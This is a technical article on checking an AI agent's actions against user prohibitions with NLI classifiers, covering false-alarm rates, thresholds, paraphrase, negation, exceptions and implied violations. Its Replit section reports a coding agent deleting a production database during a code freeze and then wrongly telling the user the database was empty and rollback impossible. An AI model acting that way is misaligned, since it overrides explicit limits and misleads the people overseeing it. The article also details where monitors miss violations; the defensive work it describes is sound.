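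MetaPermit's labels don't replace a contradiction check, because a forbidden action can still serve a request. Suppose the user bans emails to Harlow on Monday, then writes on Wednesday, "Get the client's approval for the quote." An email to J. Reed at Harlow serves that request directly, and his address is a reasonable argument for the call. MetaPermit's labelling model receives the original request, the proposed call and the results of earlier calls, so its input would not include a ban from a separate conversation. A contradiction check has the opposite weakness, since it would catch the email but miss the desk lamp. The two could run side by side.

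### Thresholds and calibration

The threshold τ_c determines how strongly the classifier must favour contradiction before the software acts. Raising it reduces false alarms and misses more violations.

In *The Consistency Illusion*, Wang and Yang (2026) set the threshold at 0.7 when they used a version of DeBERTa-v3-large to look for contradictions between the reasoning of medical agents that had agreed on an answer. A wrong flag there slightly changes an average, so a developer shouldn't simply reuse 0.7 where a wrong flag stops an email. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* avoids choosing a threshold by averaging the scores and using them only for comparison, but software that has to either hold or send an email can't do that.

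A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. Of the pairs it gives a 0.9 probability of contradiction, 90% should be contradictions. But calibration depends on the mix of pairs. About a third of the pairs in SNLI and MultiNLI are contradictions, because workers wrote one sentence for each label. Contradictions are probably far less common in an agent's ordinary work.

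### Why most alarms may be false

Suppose a user has 10 instructions in force and the agent takes 200 actions. Comparing every action with every instruction gives

10 × 200 = 2,000 pairs

Suppose also that exactly one pair is a violation, that the check catches 90% of violations, and that it raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless pairs. These rates are assumptions, chosen to be fairly generous to the classifier. The expected numbers of alarms are

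true alarms: 1 × 0.90 = 0.9

false alarms: 1,999 × 0.01 ≈ 20

and the share of alarms that are real is

0.9 / (0.9 + 20) ≈ 4%

Catching every violation would raise this only to about 5%. Lowering the false-alarm rate helps far more:

| False-alarm rate per pair | Expected false alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 4% |
| 0.1% | 2 | 31% |
| 0.01% | 0.2 | 82% |

From the user's side, the problem is interruptions. Each action faces 10 comparisons, so if the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm per action is

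1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

or about 19 of the 200 actions. A user who has approved 19 harmless actions may well approve the one real violation without reading it. In practice, errors will probably cluster, for example if the wording of one prohibition sets off the classifier whenever the agent sends an email. That is easier to fix, because the developer can rewrite the one compliance statement.

Even 1% may be optimistic for pairs on related subjects. On de Paiva and colleagues' mathematical sentences, Claude 3 labelled 8.6% of neutral pairs as contradictions, GPT-4 20.4% and Llama 3 35.5%. GPT-4 also found 98.9% of the real contradictions, so a model can have high recall and still raise many false alarms. The models are older, the test had only 93 neutral pairs, and each hypothesis was written to resemble its premise. Many pairs from an agent's work will be much easier to label, such as a ban on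 emails paired with a search for flights. A later section covers errors on neutral pairs from agents' own transcripts.

In the mathematical test, models sometimes ignored a condition in the premise. If the premise was that something was known in one special case and the hypothesis was that it was not known, without mention of the case, they answered "contradiction" when the right label was neutral. With an instruction such as "The agent books no hotel over £150 a night without the user's approval", the same mistake would lead a classifier to label the booking of a £180 room a contradiction even if the user had approved it.

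Comparing fewer pairs also reduces false alarms. If a filter leaves an average of one relevant instruction per action, there are 200 pairs and about 2 false alarms, and the share of alarms that are real rises to 31%. This assumes that the filter keeps the violated instruction and that the false-alarm rate stays at 1%. The second assumption is doubtful, since in the remaining pairs the instruction and action are on similar subjects, which makes them harder to classify.

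### Setting the threshold for rare violations

The same reasoning shows what a score is worth when violations are rare. Suppose a classifier is calibrated on data in which a third of pairs are contradictions, so the odds of a contradiction there are 1 to 2. In the example above, they are 1 to 1,999. If nothing but the mix has changed, a score *q* corresponds to new odds of

q/(1 − q) × (1/1,999) / (1/2)

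| Score *q* | Chance that the pair is a violation |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.2% |
| 0.9 | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 9% |
| 0.999 | 50% |

A score has to reach 0.999 before an alarm is as likely to be right as wrong. The true figures may be better, because the formula assumes that harmless pairs in the agent's work are as confusing as those in the training data.

A low chance of being right can still justify an alarm if the question costs the user little and the violation would cost a lot. Let F be the cost of a false alarm and V the cost of a missed violation. Holding the action is worthwhile if the chance of a violation is greater than

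F / (F + V)

If a missed violation is 100 times as bad as a needless question, this comes to about 1%, which corresponds to a score of about 0.91. Each additional question also does more harm than the one before, because users give each one less attention.

The developer should test a threshold on the agent's own work before relying on it. Harmless pairs are easy to collect from past runs in which nothing went wrong. If the check raises no alarms on *n* independent harmless pairs, the true false-alarm rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, so showing that it is under 0.1% takes around 3,000 pairs. Violations are much rarer, so the developer will probably have to write some to measure recall.

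The threshold can vary by action. An email to J. Reed can't be recalled, so a low threshold makes sense there. If the agent only saves a draft, the threshold can be higher, since the user can still delete it.

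## Violations worded differently from the instruction

An action can violate an instruction even if its description shares few words with the instruction. "A note went to J. Reed's Harlow inbox" shares only the word "Harlow" with "Don't email anyone at Harlow Ltd". This is a paraphrased violation, because the two sentences are enough to show the conflict without any other knowledge of Reed or Harlow. A search for the word "email" would miss it, but a good NLI classifier should catch it. Conversely, the description of an action that complies can share nearly all of the instruction's words.

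### The same email in different words

The premise for every row of the table below is "The agent sends no email to anyone at Harlow Ltd before the user signs off on the quote." All the actions take place before the sign-off. (These pairs and the others about Harlow below are invented, and their labels follow from the definitions.)

| Wording | Action description | Right label | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
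| Synonym | The agent messaged J. Reed at Harlow Ltd from the user's email account. | Contradiction | Messaging someone from an email account is emailing them. |
| Broader verb | The agent messaged J. Reed at Harlow Ltd. | Neutral | It could have been a text message. |
| Passive voice | J. Reed at Harlow Ltd was emailed by the agent. | Contradiction | Only the word order has changed. |
| Noun form | An email went out from the agent to J. Reed at Harlow Ltd. | Contradiction | If an email went out, the agent sent it. |
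| Narrower term | The agent emailed J. Reed, a buyer at Harlow Ltd. | Contradiction | "Anyone at Harlow" includes Reed. |
| Exception | The agent emailed nobody except J. Reed at Harlow Ltd. | Contradiction | A reader would conclude that the agent emailed Reed. |
| Double negation | The agent did not fail to email J. Reed at Harlow Ltd. | Contradiction | The two negatives cancel out. |
| Obedient, shared words | The agent saved an email to J. Reed at Harlow Ltd without sending it. | Neutral | The instruction forbids sending, not drafting. |
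| Obedient, shared words | J. Reed at Harlow Ltd sent an email to the agent. | Neutral | Reed is the sender. |
| Obedient, shared words | The agent sent an email about Harlow Ltd to Dana at Dunmore. | Neutral | Harlow is the subject of the email, not the recipient. |

The instruction can also vary. Users often forbid something without saying "don't", or forbid it with an exception.

| Instruction | Compliance statement | Contradicts it | Does not contradict it |
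|---|---|---|---|
| "Hold off on emailing Harlow until I've signed off." | The agent holds off on emailing anyone at Harlow Ltd until the user signs off. | The agent emails J. Reed at Harlow Ltd before the user signs off. | The agent emails J. Reed at Harlow Ltd after the user signs off. |
| "Leave the Harlow folder alone." | The agent leaves the Harlow folder alone. | The agent renames a file in the Harlow folder. | The agent renames a file in the Dunmore folder. |
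| "Only email Reed at Harlow." | The agent sends no email to anyone at Harlow Ltd other than J. Reed. | The agent emails M. Shaw at Harlow Ltd. | The agent emails J. Reed at Harlow Ltd. |
| "Don't leave Dana out of any email to the client." | The agent leaves Dana out of no email to the client. | The agent emails the client without copying in Dana. | The agent emails the client and copies in Dana. |

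Some of these phrases are vague even to people. "Leave the folder alone" clearly rules out renaming a file in it, but the user may or may not mind the agent reading one.

The word "only" raises a different problem. *Selection Shapes the Boundary* (2026) notes that semanticists still debate its logic. "The agent emails only J. Reed" could imply that the agent does email Reed, so emailing nobody would contradict it. The compliance statement in the table avoids this by forbidding emails to anyone at Harlow except Reed.

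### Classes and their members

A ban on emailing anyone at Harlow covers Reed, Shaw and everybody else there. A requirement to email someone at Harlow does not demand an email to each of them. If *M* is the set of people at Harlow and *E* the set of people the agent emails, three possible instructions amount to

"Email nobody at Harlow": M ∩ E = ∅

"Email someone at Harlow": M ∩ E ≠ ∅

"Email everyone at Harlow": M ⊆ E

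One email to Reed breaks the ban and fulfils the requirement to email someone. Only the requirement with "everyone" extends to each member.

| Compliance statement | Action description | Right label |
|---|---|---|
| The agent emails nobody at Harlow. | The agent emails Reed at Harlow. | Contradiction |
| The agent does not email Reed at Harlow. | The agent emails someone at Harlow. | Neutral |
| The agent emails someone at Harlow. | The agent does not email Shaw at Harlow. | Neutral |
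| The agent emails everyone at Harlow. | The agent does not email Shaw at Harlow. | Contradiction |

*HELP* (2019) explains this kind of inference as word replacement. In an ordinary positive sentence, replacing a word with a broader one gives a sentence that follows from the original, so "The agent emailed Reed" entails "The agent emailed someone". Negation reverses the direction, so the replacement must be narrower. If Reed works at Harlow, "The agent emailed nobody at Harlow" entails "The agent did not email Reed", but a ban on emailing Reed implies nothing about his colleagues.

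Negation reverses the direction of entailment, and classifiers have handled this poorly. *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (2020) tested this with pairs such as "dance" and "move", where dancing entails moving but *not moving* entails *not dancing*. Models trained on SNLI or MultiNLI failed when negation was involved, although they solved the task after training on examples of it. *Can neural networks understand monotonicity reasoning?* (2019) found that accuracy depended on which direction was more common in the training data.

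A classifier with this weakness could miss the email in the first row above, or raise a false alarm in the second by treating a ban on Reed as a ban on the whole company. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated these measurements on current classifiers. A developer can reduce the risk by adding the class to the action description, as in "The agent emails J. Reed, who is someone at Harlow Ltd", so that the classifier has less to infer.

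### When shared words look like agreement

The best-known study of shortcuts in NLI, *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019), tests whether classifiers assume that a premise entails any hypothesis made from its words. A classifier that assumes this would wrongly conclude that "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The doctor paid the actor". The study's test set, HANS, also covers two narrower versions of the assumption, in which the hypothesis is an unbroken string of words from the premise or a complete phrase or clause within it. Each of the three versions has ten sentence templates, five where the shortcut gives the right answer and five where it doesn't, with 1,000 pairs generated from each template.

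Four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, did well on MultiNLI's test set. On the HANS pairs where the shortcut fails, they mostly scored under 10%, where guessing would score 50%. BERT misclassified every pair that swapped the subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

This error matters most when the software checks whether the agent has fulfilled a requirement, because that check tests whether the action, as the premise, entails the requirement. Suppose the user asks the agent to email Reed, but Reed emails the agent first. "The agent was emailed by J. Reed" contains every word of "The agent emailed J. Reed", so a classifier that relies on word overlap would mark the request as fulfilled, and the agent might never send the email.

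Prohibitions are more exposed to the negation shortcut that Williams and colleagues suspected. MultiNLI's training data contains 2,158 pairs that support the word-overlap assumption and only 261 that go against it. In 133 of those 261, the premise has a negation and the hypothesis does not, as in "I don't care" and "I care". McCoy and colleagues suggest that a model could account for these by learning to answer "contradiction" whenever only the premise has a negation. A prohibition paired with an action has the same pattern. The shortcut would catch many real violations, but it would also flag the email that Reed sent to the agent. A developer who tested only violations would see high recall and miss such false positives.

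An instruction can prohibit an action without using "no" or "not", as in "The agent holds off on emailing J. Reed". The violation, "The agent emails J. Reed", repeats most of those words. A classifier that treats negation words as a sign of contradiction and shared words as a sign of entailment might therefore label it an entailment. Rewriting "holds off on emailing" as "sends no email to" is probably safer, even though a good classifier should handle either wording.

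Newer training methods reduce the overlap problem but don't remove it. *UNMASK* (2026) trained the smaller version of BERT in the usual way and again got 84.6% on MultiNLI and 9.5% on the misleading word-overlap pairs in HANS. Correcting for shortcuts found in the training data raised the HANS score to 54.3%, with little change on MultiNLI. The 54.3% is an average over three training runs with a standard deviation of 18.9 points, so two models trained in the same way could behave very differently. BERT is also an old model, and later ones may score higher on HANS even before this correction.

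Large language models may rely on related shortcuts. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) removed the nouns from NLI pairs and measured how much of their above-chance performance systems retained. Systems that answered without reasoning first kept 36% to 72% on MultiNLI and 14% to 29% on ANLI, a harder collection whose writers tried to fool earlier models. The study attributes the difference to shortcuts in the datasets, because eight language models showed a similar pattern on 368 new pairs that could not have been in their training data. A high MultiNLI score is therefore weak evidence that a model used to check an agent's actions takes the nouns into account, and only the nouns distinguish a forbidden email to Harlow from a permitted one to Dunmore. The study does not establish how much of the effect comes from word overlap.

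### Negation in newer models

Direct evidence on how current models handle negated instructions comes mostly from tasks other than NLI. *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026) tested ethical decisions, counting disagreement with "should not do X" as endorsement of X. Open-source models endorsed the action 29% of the time when the question used the form "should do X", 80% with "should not do X", and 97% with a more complex negated form. Commercial models were much less affected. Although the study did not test NLI, a model that responds this way to "They should not rob the store" would be a poor judge of whether an action violates a prohibition.

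Negation itself may not be the whole cause. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, asked models for answers of an exact length and changed only how the request was phrased. Eleven models obeyed the following versions at these rates:

| Request | Obeyed |
|---|---|
| "Answer using exactly N words." | 49.5% |
| "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words." | 50.1% |
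| "Never use more or fewer than N words." | 40.8% |
| "Do not use more or fewer than N words." | 39.0% |
| "Avoid using any number of words other than N." | 28.9% |

The double negative did no harm. In a further comparison with nine models, a positive sentence that put the number at the end lowered the rate from 54.9% to 36.7%, nearly as far as the "avoid" form did. Word order and length therefore matter as well as negation. The models were writing answers, not comparing two sentences, so the figures don't directly measure how an NLI classifier would perform. They do suggest that a developer should test several forms of a compliance statement rather than assume that the form people find simplest works best.

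### Exceptions

The requests that Zhan and colleagues phrased as exceptions, such as "Use no word count except N", also did worse than the plain request. Stronger evidence comes from contracts, which often state a general ban and then make exceptions to it. Koreeda and Manning (2021) call this negation by exception in *ContractNLI*. Their example is a clause that forbids the recipient of confidential information from disclosing it to anyone "except its employees or partners". The first half seems to forbid telling an employee, but the exception allows it.

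The ContractNLI dataset pairs 607 non-disclosure agreements with the same 17 hypotheses. Annotators took each contract as the premise and decided whether it entails, contradicts or does not mention each hypothesis. This is similar to checking an action against an instruction, since both start from a text that sets rules, but the hypotheses describe a contract's terms rather than anyone's actions.

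Koreeda and Manning compared a fine-tuned BERT model's accuracy on pairs with and without an exception, using only pairs whose correct label was entailment or contradiction. They gave equal weight to each hypothesis's more common and less common labels.

| Where the exception was | Accuracy without an exception | Accuracy with one | Rarer label, without | Rarer label, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
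| Same sentence or list item | 84% | 66% | 77% | 40% |
| Elsewhere in the contract | 85% | 45% | 72% | 0% |

The rarer label applied to only 6% or 7% of the pairs with an exception, so the figures in the last column are based on few cases. The drop is still large enough to affect how software should store exceptions. If the user bans emails to Harlow and later allows one to Reed with the brochure, software that gives its classifier only the ban will hold that email.

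One solution is to write the exception into the compliance statement, but given these results, two short checks may work better than one long sentence. The software first tests the action against the ban alone. If it finds a contradiction, it tests whether the action, as the premise, entails "The agent emails J. Reed the brochure", and releases the email only if it does. It must also check that the email contains nothing else.

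Current language models have not overtaken the fine-tuned classifier on these contracts. Baratov, van Stein and Verberne (2026), in *Breaking Bureaucracy*, tested ten open-weight models that had not been trained on the task. The best, Gemma-4 26B, reached 81.2% accuracy, compared with 86.9% for Koreeda and Manning's model. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, got 83.2% from Gemini 3.1 Pro, 82.4% from Claude Sonnet 5 and 81.8% from GPT-6 Astra. Koreeda and Manning's model had the advantage of training on contracts labelled by the same annotators, with the same 17 hypotheses. A developer checking one user's instructions will rarely have such data.

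Accuracy also hides how well models detect contradictions, because only 220 of the 2,091 test pairs are contradictions. Gemma's F1 score for contradiction, which combines precision and recall, was 0.44 out of 1, compared with 0.36 for the fine-tuned model. The score is an average over all 17 hypotheses, some of which contracts rarely contradict, so a few cases can change it. In Zhang and colleagues' contract study, Sonnet was right on about 66% of contradictions and 85% of hypotheses that the contract did not mention. Jev, a cheaper model that chooses from fixed answers, was right on 92% of contradictions and 60% of unmentioned hypotheses, so it would catch more violations but raise more false alarms. That comparison included only 13 contradictions, though, so the difference in recall is uncertain.

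Baratov and colleagues checked whether each model gave higher probability to its correct labels than to its wrong ones. For contradictions, only the two smallest Gemma models did so reliably. Adjusting the confidence threshold may therefore do little to help a developer who uses a general language model to produce NLI labels.

### Labels that change when the wording does

The errors so far involve particular constructions. A more general test is to reword a sentence without changing its meaning and see whether the label stays the same. Arakelyan, Liu and Augenstein (2024), in *Semantic Sensitivities and Inconsistent Predictions*, did this with six NLI classifiers trained on MultiNLI. For each pair that a classifier had labelled correctly, they had a language model write five new versions of the hypothesis. They kept a version only if the same classifier predicted entailment in both directions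 between it and the original. Two people reviewed 100 of the rewordings and found 99% equivalent.

At least one of the five rewordings changed the label for an average of 12.9% of MultiNLI pairs, and 23.7% of pairs from SNLI and ANLI, which the classifiers were not trained on. For the larger DeBERTa models, the MultiNLI rate was still at least 11.5%. The rates may be higher for rewordings in general, because the filter removed any that the classifier wrongly labeled as changing the meaning. *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that includes the same work, reports that the effect hardly depended on model size, but its experiments did not include large language models.

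Two papers from 2025 tested the effect of paraphrasing on related tasks. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* found that paraphrasing multiple-choice questions lowered the accuracy of two 7-billion-parameter models by 6 to 10 percentage points. *Guarding the Meaning* examined guard models, which label text as safe or unsafe. Paraphrasing reversed 36% to 75% of confident "unsafe" labels, depending on the model, but under 1% of confident "safe" labels. If contradiction checks behave similarly, rewording will hide violations far more often than it creates false alarms. However, the percentages for unsafe text include round numbers such as 50 and 75, which suggests that some models had confidently labelled few texts unsafe.

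Accuracy alone doesn't reveal how much wording matters. Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, collected 7,782 human paraphrases of 1,000 reasoning problems and grouped the versions of each problem together. If θ is the share of versions in a group that a model gets right, they define its consistency as

P_C = E[θ²] + E[(1 − θ)²]

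where E is the average over groups. This is the chance that two versions of a problem are both right or both wrong. A model with 80% accuracy could get every version of 80% of the problems right and every version of the others wrong, which gives a consistency of 1. It could also get 80% of the versions right in every group, which gives 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

On problems based on SNLI, a fine-tuned RoBERTa model (a successor to BERT) had an accuracy of 84.6% and a consistency of 90.1%. An early GPT-3 model was almost as consistent, at 88.0%, but its accuracy was 51.3%, little better than guessing. These rates may not carry over to NLI, because the problems asked whether new information made a conclusion more or less likely, not which of the three NLI labels applied, but the distinction between consistency and accuracy still holds. Zhang and colleagues asked Jev about each of 93 contract hypotheses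 twelve times, three times in each of four request formats. It gave the same answer all twelve times for 84 of them, and 17 of those answers were wrong. A majority vote over repeated requests would not have corrected them.

### A test for paraphrased violations

A developer can measure these errors directly by writing several versions of each action and running the complete check on all of them.

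1. Choose the instructions to test, including some with exceptions and some that forbid things indirectly. Fix the compliance statements and the threshold.
2. For each instruction, write down actions that break it and obedient actions that resemble them, such as saving a draft or emailing another company about Harlow.
3. Ask people to write the same number of paraphrases, *m*, of each action. In three of the four datasets that Srikanth and colleagues used, RoBERTa was more consistent on machine-written paraphrases than on human ones, so a test made only by a model may be too easy.
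4. Have someone else confirm that every paraphrase keeps the right label. "Messaged" for "emailed" would fail here.
5. Run the check and count the alarms.

Three figures summarise the results:

recall = alarms on violating descriptions / all violating descriptions

false-alarm rate = alarms on obedient descriptions / all obedient descriptions

share of groups that change = groups with some alarms but not *m* / all groups

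The example below uses invented counts to show the arithmetic. It has eight actions with five paraphrases each, and two imaginary checks, A and B.

| Action, before the sign-off | Right verdict | Alarms from A | Alarms from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails J. Reed at Harlow | Violation | 5 | 5 |
| Forwards the quote to M. Shaw at Harlow by email | Violation | 5 | 5 |
| Replies to an email from J. Reed at Harlow | Violation | 3 | 5 |
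| Emails Dana at Dunmore and copies in J. Reed at Harlow | Violation | 2 | 0 |
| Saves a draft email to J. Reed at Harlow | No violation | 3 | 5 |
| Emails Dana at Dunmore about Harlow | No violation | 2 | 0 |
| Reads an email from J. Reed at Harlow | No violation | 0 | 0 |
| Emails Dana at Dunmore about parking | No violation | 0 | 0 |

Checks A and B both have a recall of 15/20 = 75% and a false-alarm rate of 5/20 = 25%. But A's verdict changes with the wording in four of the eight groups, while B's never does. On Srikanth and colleagues' measure, A's consistency is 0.76, the average of four groups at 1 and four at 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, and B's is 1.

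The remedies differ too. B always overlooks people who are copied in and always treats a draft as a sent email, so the developer could correct the descriptions of those two actions. For A, the developer could use a template to standardise the wording, based on whichever sentence did best in the test. Templates can't standardise what the user writes, so the developer should also run the same test with paraphrased instructions and fixed actions.

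The share of groups that change depends on how many paraphrases there are. If a check misses each description of a violation independently with probability *q*, the chance that its verdict changes within a group is

1 − (1 − q)^m − q^m

When *q* is 10%, the figure is 18% for two paraphrases and 41% for five. Developers can therefore compare their figures only if they used the same number of paraphrases, *m*.

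Eight groups are far too few for a real test. Paraphrases of one action tend to succeed or fail together, so adding paraphrases can't replace adding actions. If a check catches every version of every violation in 300 independent groups, it probably fails on fewer than about 1% of similar groups, by the same 3/*n* rule as for false alarms. The developer still has to measure the false-alarm rate on the agent's ordinary work, because they chose the obedient actions in this test to be confusing.

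## Violations that follow only with further knowledge

Suppose that, before the user signs off on the quote, the agent emails `jo.reed84@mail.example`. Nothing in that address points to Harlow Ltd, so a description of the email is neutral towards the Harlow instruction. But if the address is the private one of Jo Reed, who works at Harlow, the agent has done what the user forbade. A classifier that handled every change of wording perfectly would still miss it. This is an implied violation, an action that breaks the instruction only given facts that neither text states. (This example and the others below are invented, apart from the Replit incident, and all the labels follow from the definitions.)

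### Adding the missing fact

Let *p* be the compliance statement, *h* the action description and *b* a true background fact, with [x] again standing for the situations in which sentence x is true. An implied violation meets two conditions:

[p] ∩ [h] ≠ ∅

[p] ∩ [b] ∩ [h] = ∅

The compliance statement and the action description can both be true (the first condition), but not once the fact holds (the second). If the premise is "The agent sends no email to anyone at Harlow Ltd before the user signs off on the quote", the right label for the email to the private address is neutral. Adding "jo.reed84@mail.example belongs to Jo Reed, who works at Harlow Ltd" to the premise changes the right label to contradiction.

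The fact must also be compatible with each sentence separately:

[p] ∩ [b] ≠ ∅ and [b] ∩ [h] ≠ ∅

Any fact added to the premise must be consistent with the instruction alone and with the description of the action alone, or a contradiction won't show that the action broke the instruction. Suppose the user said not to email anyone at Harlow before the sign-off, and the agent then emailed Jo Reed. Adding "The agent emailed M. Shaw at Harlow on Tuesday, before the sign-off" would make the premise contradict itself, so even a weather search would count as a violation. Adding "The agent has sent no email to Jo Reed" would contradict the description whatever the user had asked for, and one of the two records would be wrong.

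In set terms, the fact can join either the premise or, like the details in an earlier section, the action description. Keeping it in the premise makes it easier to run the pair with and without the fact. The software could proceed as follows:

1. Test the compliance statement against the action description. If they contradict each other, the software needs no further facts.
2. Otherwise, look up the people, addresses, files and tools involved in trusted records, add the results to the premise and test again.
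3. If the label is now contradiction, remove the facts one at a time to find which ones the label depends on.
4. Test those facts against the description without the instruction. If the contradiction remains, check the records for an error.
5. If it disappears, hold the action and show the user the facts and their sources.

The software has to add related facts together in the second step. For example, "The address belongs to Jo Reed" and "Jo Reed works at Harlow" may come from different records, and neither produces a contradiction alone. No published study seems to have tested this procedure on agents.

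### Five constructed cases

In each row below, the right label is neutral without the background fact and contradiction with it.

| Kind | Compliance statement | Action description | Background fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | The agent sends no email to anyone at Harlow Ltd before the user signs off on the quote. | The agent emails jo.reed84@mail.example before the user signs off on the quote. | The address belongs to Jo Reed, who works at Harlow Ltd. |
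| Side effect | The agent sends no email to anyone at Harlow Ltd before the user signs off on the quote. | The agent adds Jo Reed at Harlow Ltd to a calendar meeting before the user signs off on the quote. | The calendar emails an invitation to everyone the agent adds. |
| Running total | The agent spends no more than £500 on office furniture in May. | The agent buys an office chair for £160 on 20 May. | The agent bought a desk for £190 and shelves for £180 earlier in May. |
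| Timing | The agent does not publish the announcement before 9 a.m. in New York on Tuesday. | The agent publishes the announcement at 10 a.m. on Tuesday by the server's clock. | The server's clock is five hours ahead of New York. |
| Purpose | Priya does not find out about her party before Saturday. | The agent puts an invitation to Priya's party on the team calendar on Wednesday. | Priya reads the team calendar every morning. |

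The identity fact could come from the user's address book or an old email signature. An outdated entry would cause a false alarm. If nobody recorded his private address, the software has no fact to add and the email goes out.

To find out about the side effect, the developer can read the calendar's documentation or add a test account to a meeting and see what arrives. Some calendars let the organiser turn invitations off, and the software will then raise a false alarm because it relies on a fact that doesn't hold. If the documentation doesn't mention the emails, the software will miss the violation. A classifier may have learned from its training data that calendars usually send invitations by email, but it can't have learned who owns a private address.

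As with the hotel bookings discussed earlier, no single purchase breaks the limit, but the three together come to £530. Payment records can show the earlier purchases, and a simple counter can add them up more reliably than a classifier. An unrecorded refund would cause a false alarm, and a purchase on another card could lead to a missed violation.

The software should calculate the time difference rather than store it. A server on London time is usually five hours ahead of New York, but only four for a few weeks each year because the two cities change their clocks on different dates. In those weeks, an announcement at 1.30 p.m. in London appears at 9.30 a.m. in New York, which the user allows. Software that always subtracted five hours would get 8.30 a.m. and block it.

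The party is the least certain case because the compliance statement is about what Priya learns. She reads the calendar every morning, so she will very likely see the invitation, which is enough for a contradiction by the usual standard. The calendar's sharing settings show whether she can open it but not whether she does. If she is on leave all week, flagging a contradiction is probably a false alarm.

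An instruction may also depend on secrecy that the user never mentions. Taken literally, "Invite the whole team to Priya's surprise party" would require the agent to invite Priya. To avoid that, whoever writes the compliance statement has to know that a surprise party is kept secret from the person it is for.

### The Replit incident

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* dates the event to 18 July. Lemkin had declared what Fortune (2025) calls a "code and action freeze", meant to prevent any changes to live systems. The deletion wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

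Most of the detail comes from Lemkin's posts and from the agent's answers to his questions. In a post of 20 July that NDTV reproduced, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the main point, that an agent working in development had deleted data from the production database.

Heise's *Artificial intelligence*, a news report on the case, gives the command as `npm run db:push`. `npm run` starts a script that the project defines, so you can't tell from the words alone what the command does. The table shows tests of the description "The agent runs `npm run db:push` without the user's permission" against two possible compliance statements.

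| Compliance statement | Facts added to the premise | Right label |
|---|---|---|
| The agent changes nothing without the user's permission. | None | Neutral |
| The agent changes nothing without the user's permission. | The command alters a database. | Contradiction |
| The agent changes nothing in the production system. | The command alters a database. | Neutral |
| The agent changes nothing in the production system. | The command alters a database, and it is the production database. | Contradiction |

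The violation is only implied if the description gives just the command the agent ran. "The agent deletes the production database without the user's permission" contradicts both statements with no further facts. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze and deletes entire company* quotes the user's explicit directive that there were to be "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". According to Heise, a project file called `replit.md` contained a similar rule and also required the agent to show every proposed change first. An extractor that read only Lemkin's chat messages could have missed that second requirement.

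The software could have found the missing facts in the project's script definitions and database connection settings. The agent was a poor source for them because, before the deletion was discovered, it had reported that the database appeared empty. If the software had accepted this report as a background fact, a command that wiped the database would have appeared to delete nothing. A check against "The agent deletes no customer data" might then have allowed the command, although a ban on all changes would still have applied.

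The agent also told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back, but Fortune reports that he recovered the data manually. According to Replit's documentation, quoted in The Stack, a rollback included database changes. A developer who relied on the agent for facts about its own tools would have been wrong about rollback.

Masad responded by introducing automatic separation between development and production databases, and Replit's documentation now describes them as separate. If the separation works, a command run in development can't reach live data, so protecting that data no longer depends on a classifier identifying what the command does. Replit also began work on a mode that lets the agent plan without changing anything.

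### How classifiers handle implied meaning

Records can supply facts about addresses and databases, but readers also draw on unwritten general knowledge. Havaldar, Alvari and colleagues (2025), in *Entailed Between the Lines*, tested whether NLI classifiers do the same. They call an entailment explicit if it follows from the words and grammar, and implied if it also requires something more, such as reasoning, world knowledge or an understanding of conversation. If Diane asks whether Sophie would like to go to a party and Sophie answers, "I am too tired," the explicit entailment is that Sophie claims to be tired, and the implied one is that she would rather not go.

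Researchers built one NLI dataset by having Gemini-Pro, a Google language model, rewrite existing collections of indirect answers and social norms. It has 10,000 premises, each with an implied entailment, an explicit entailment, a neutral hypothesis and a contradiction. They then trained copies of one model, T5-XXL, on four older NLI collections and tested them on the new entailments. Crowd workers and a language model had jointly produced one of the four, WANLI.

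| Training collection | Implied entailments recognised | Explicit entailments recognised | Estimated share of implied entailments in the collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 50.0% | 94.3% | 9.3% |
| MultiNLI | 52.8% | 96.5% | 3.7% |
| WANLI | 52.5% | 90.5% | 5.5% |
| ANLI | 71.4% | 98.3% | 15.7% |

The model recognised implied entailments best when it was trained on the collection that contained the most of them. After training on the new dataset, it recognised 88.5% of them, and its accuracy on the older collections barely changed. Among general language models given eight worked examples, scores ranged from 60.8% for GPT-4o to 73.8% for Claude 3 Sonnet. The last two tests also required the models to tell implied entailments from explicit ones, so some of their errors would be harmless when checking an agent's actions. Newer models may do better.

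These figures are for entailment, but checking an action against a prohibition requires detecting contradiction. The benefit of special training may also be limited to text like the training data. A model trained only on conversations scored 96.5% on conversations but 69.5% on descriptions of social situations, and an agent's tool calls resemble neither.

The findings apply most directly to the user's instruction. "I'd like Harlow to hear the price from me" contains no prohibition, but most readers would conclude that the agent shouldn't tell Harlow the price. A classifier trained on MultiNLI could easily label an email giving Harlow the price as neutral. It is safer to infer the prohibition when storing the instruction, while the user is still there to confirm it.

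### Harmless steps that add up to a violation

Data leaks can build up in the same way as the furniture purchases. An agent may read customer records, save them to a working file and then email the team a summary that still contains the raw data. Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SAFETYDRIFT*, built a monitor for such sequences. It keeps a running record of the most sensitive data the agent has accessed (*d*), the most powerful kind of tool it has used (*t*) and how far its actions can be undone (*r*). An action with the values d′, t′ and r′ updates the record:

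(d, t, r) becomes (max(d, d′), max(t, t′), r′)

An agent that has read a password therefore stays marked as having read one. Twelve rules turn the record into one of five risk levels, from "safe" to "violated". The monitor then estimates the chance of reaching "violated" within *n* steps as

[Pⁿ] at row *i*, column "violated"

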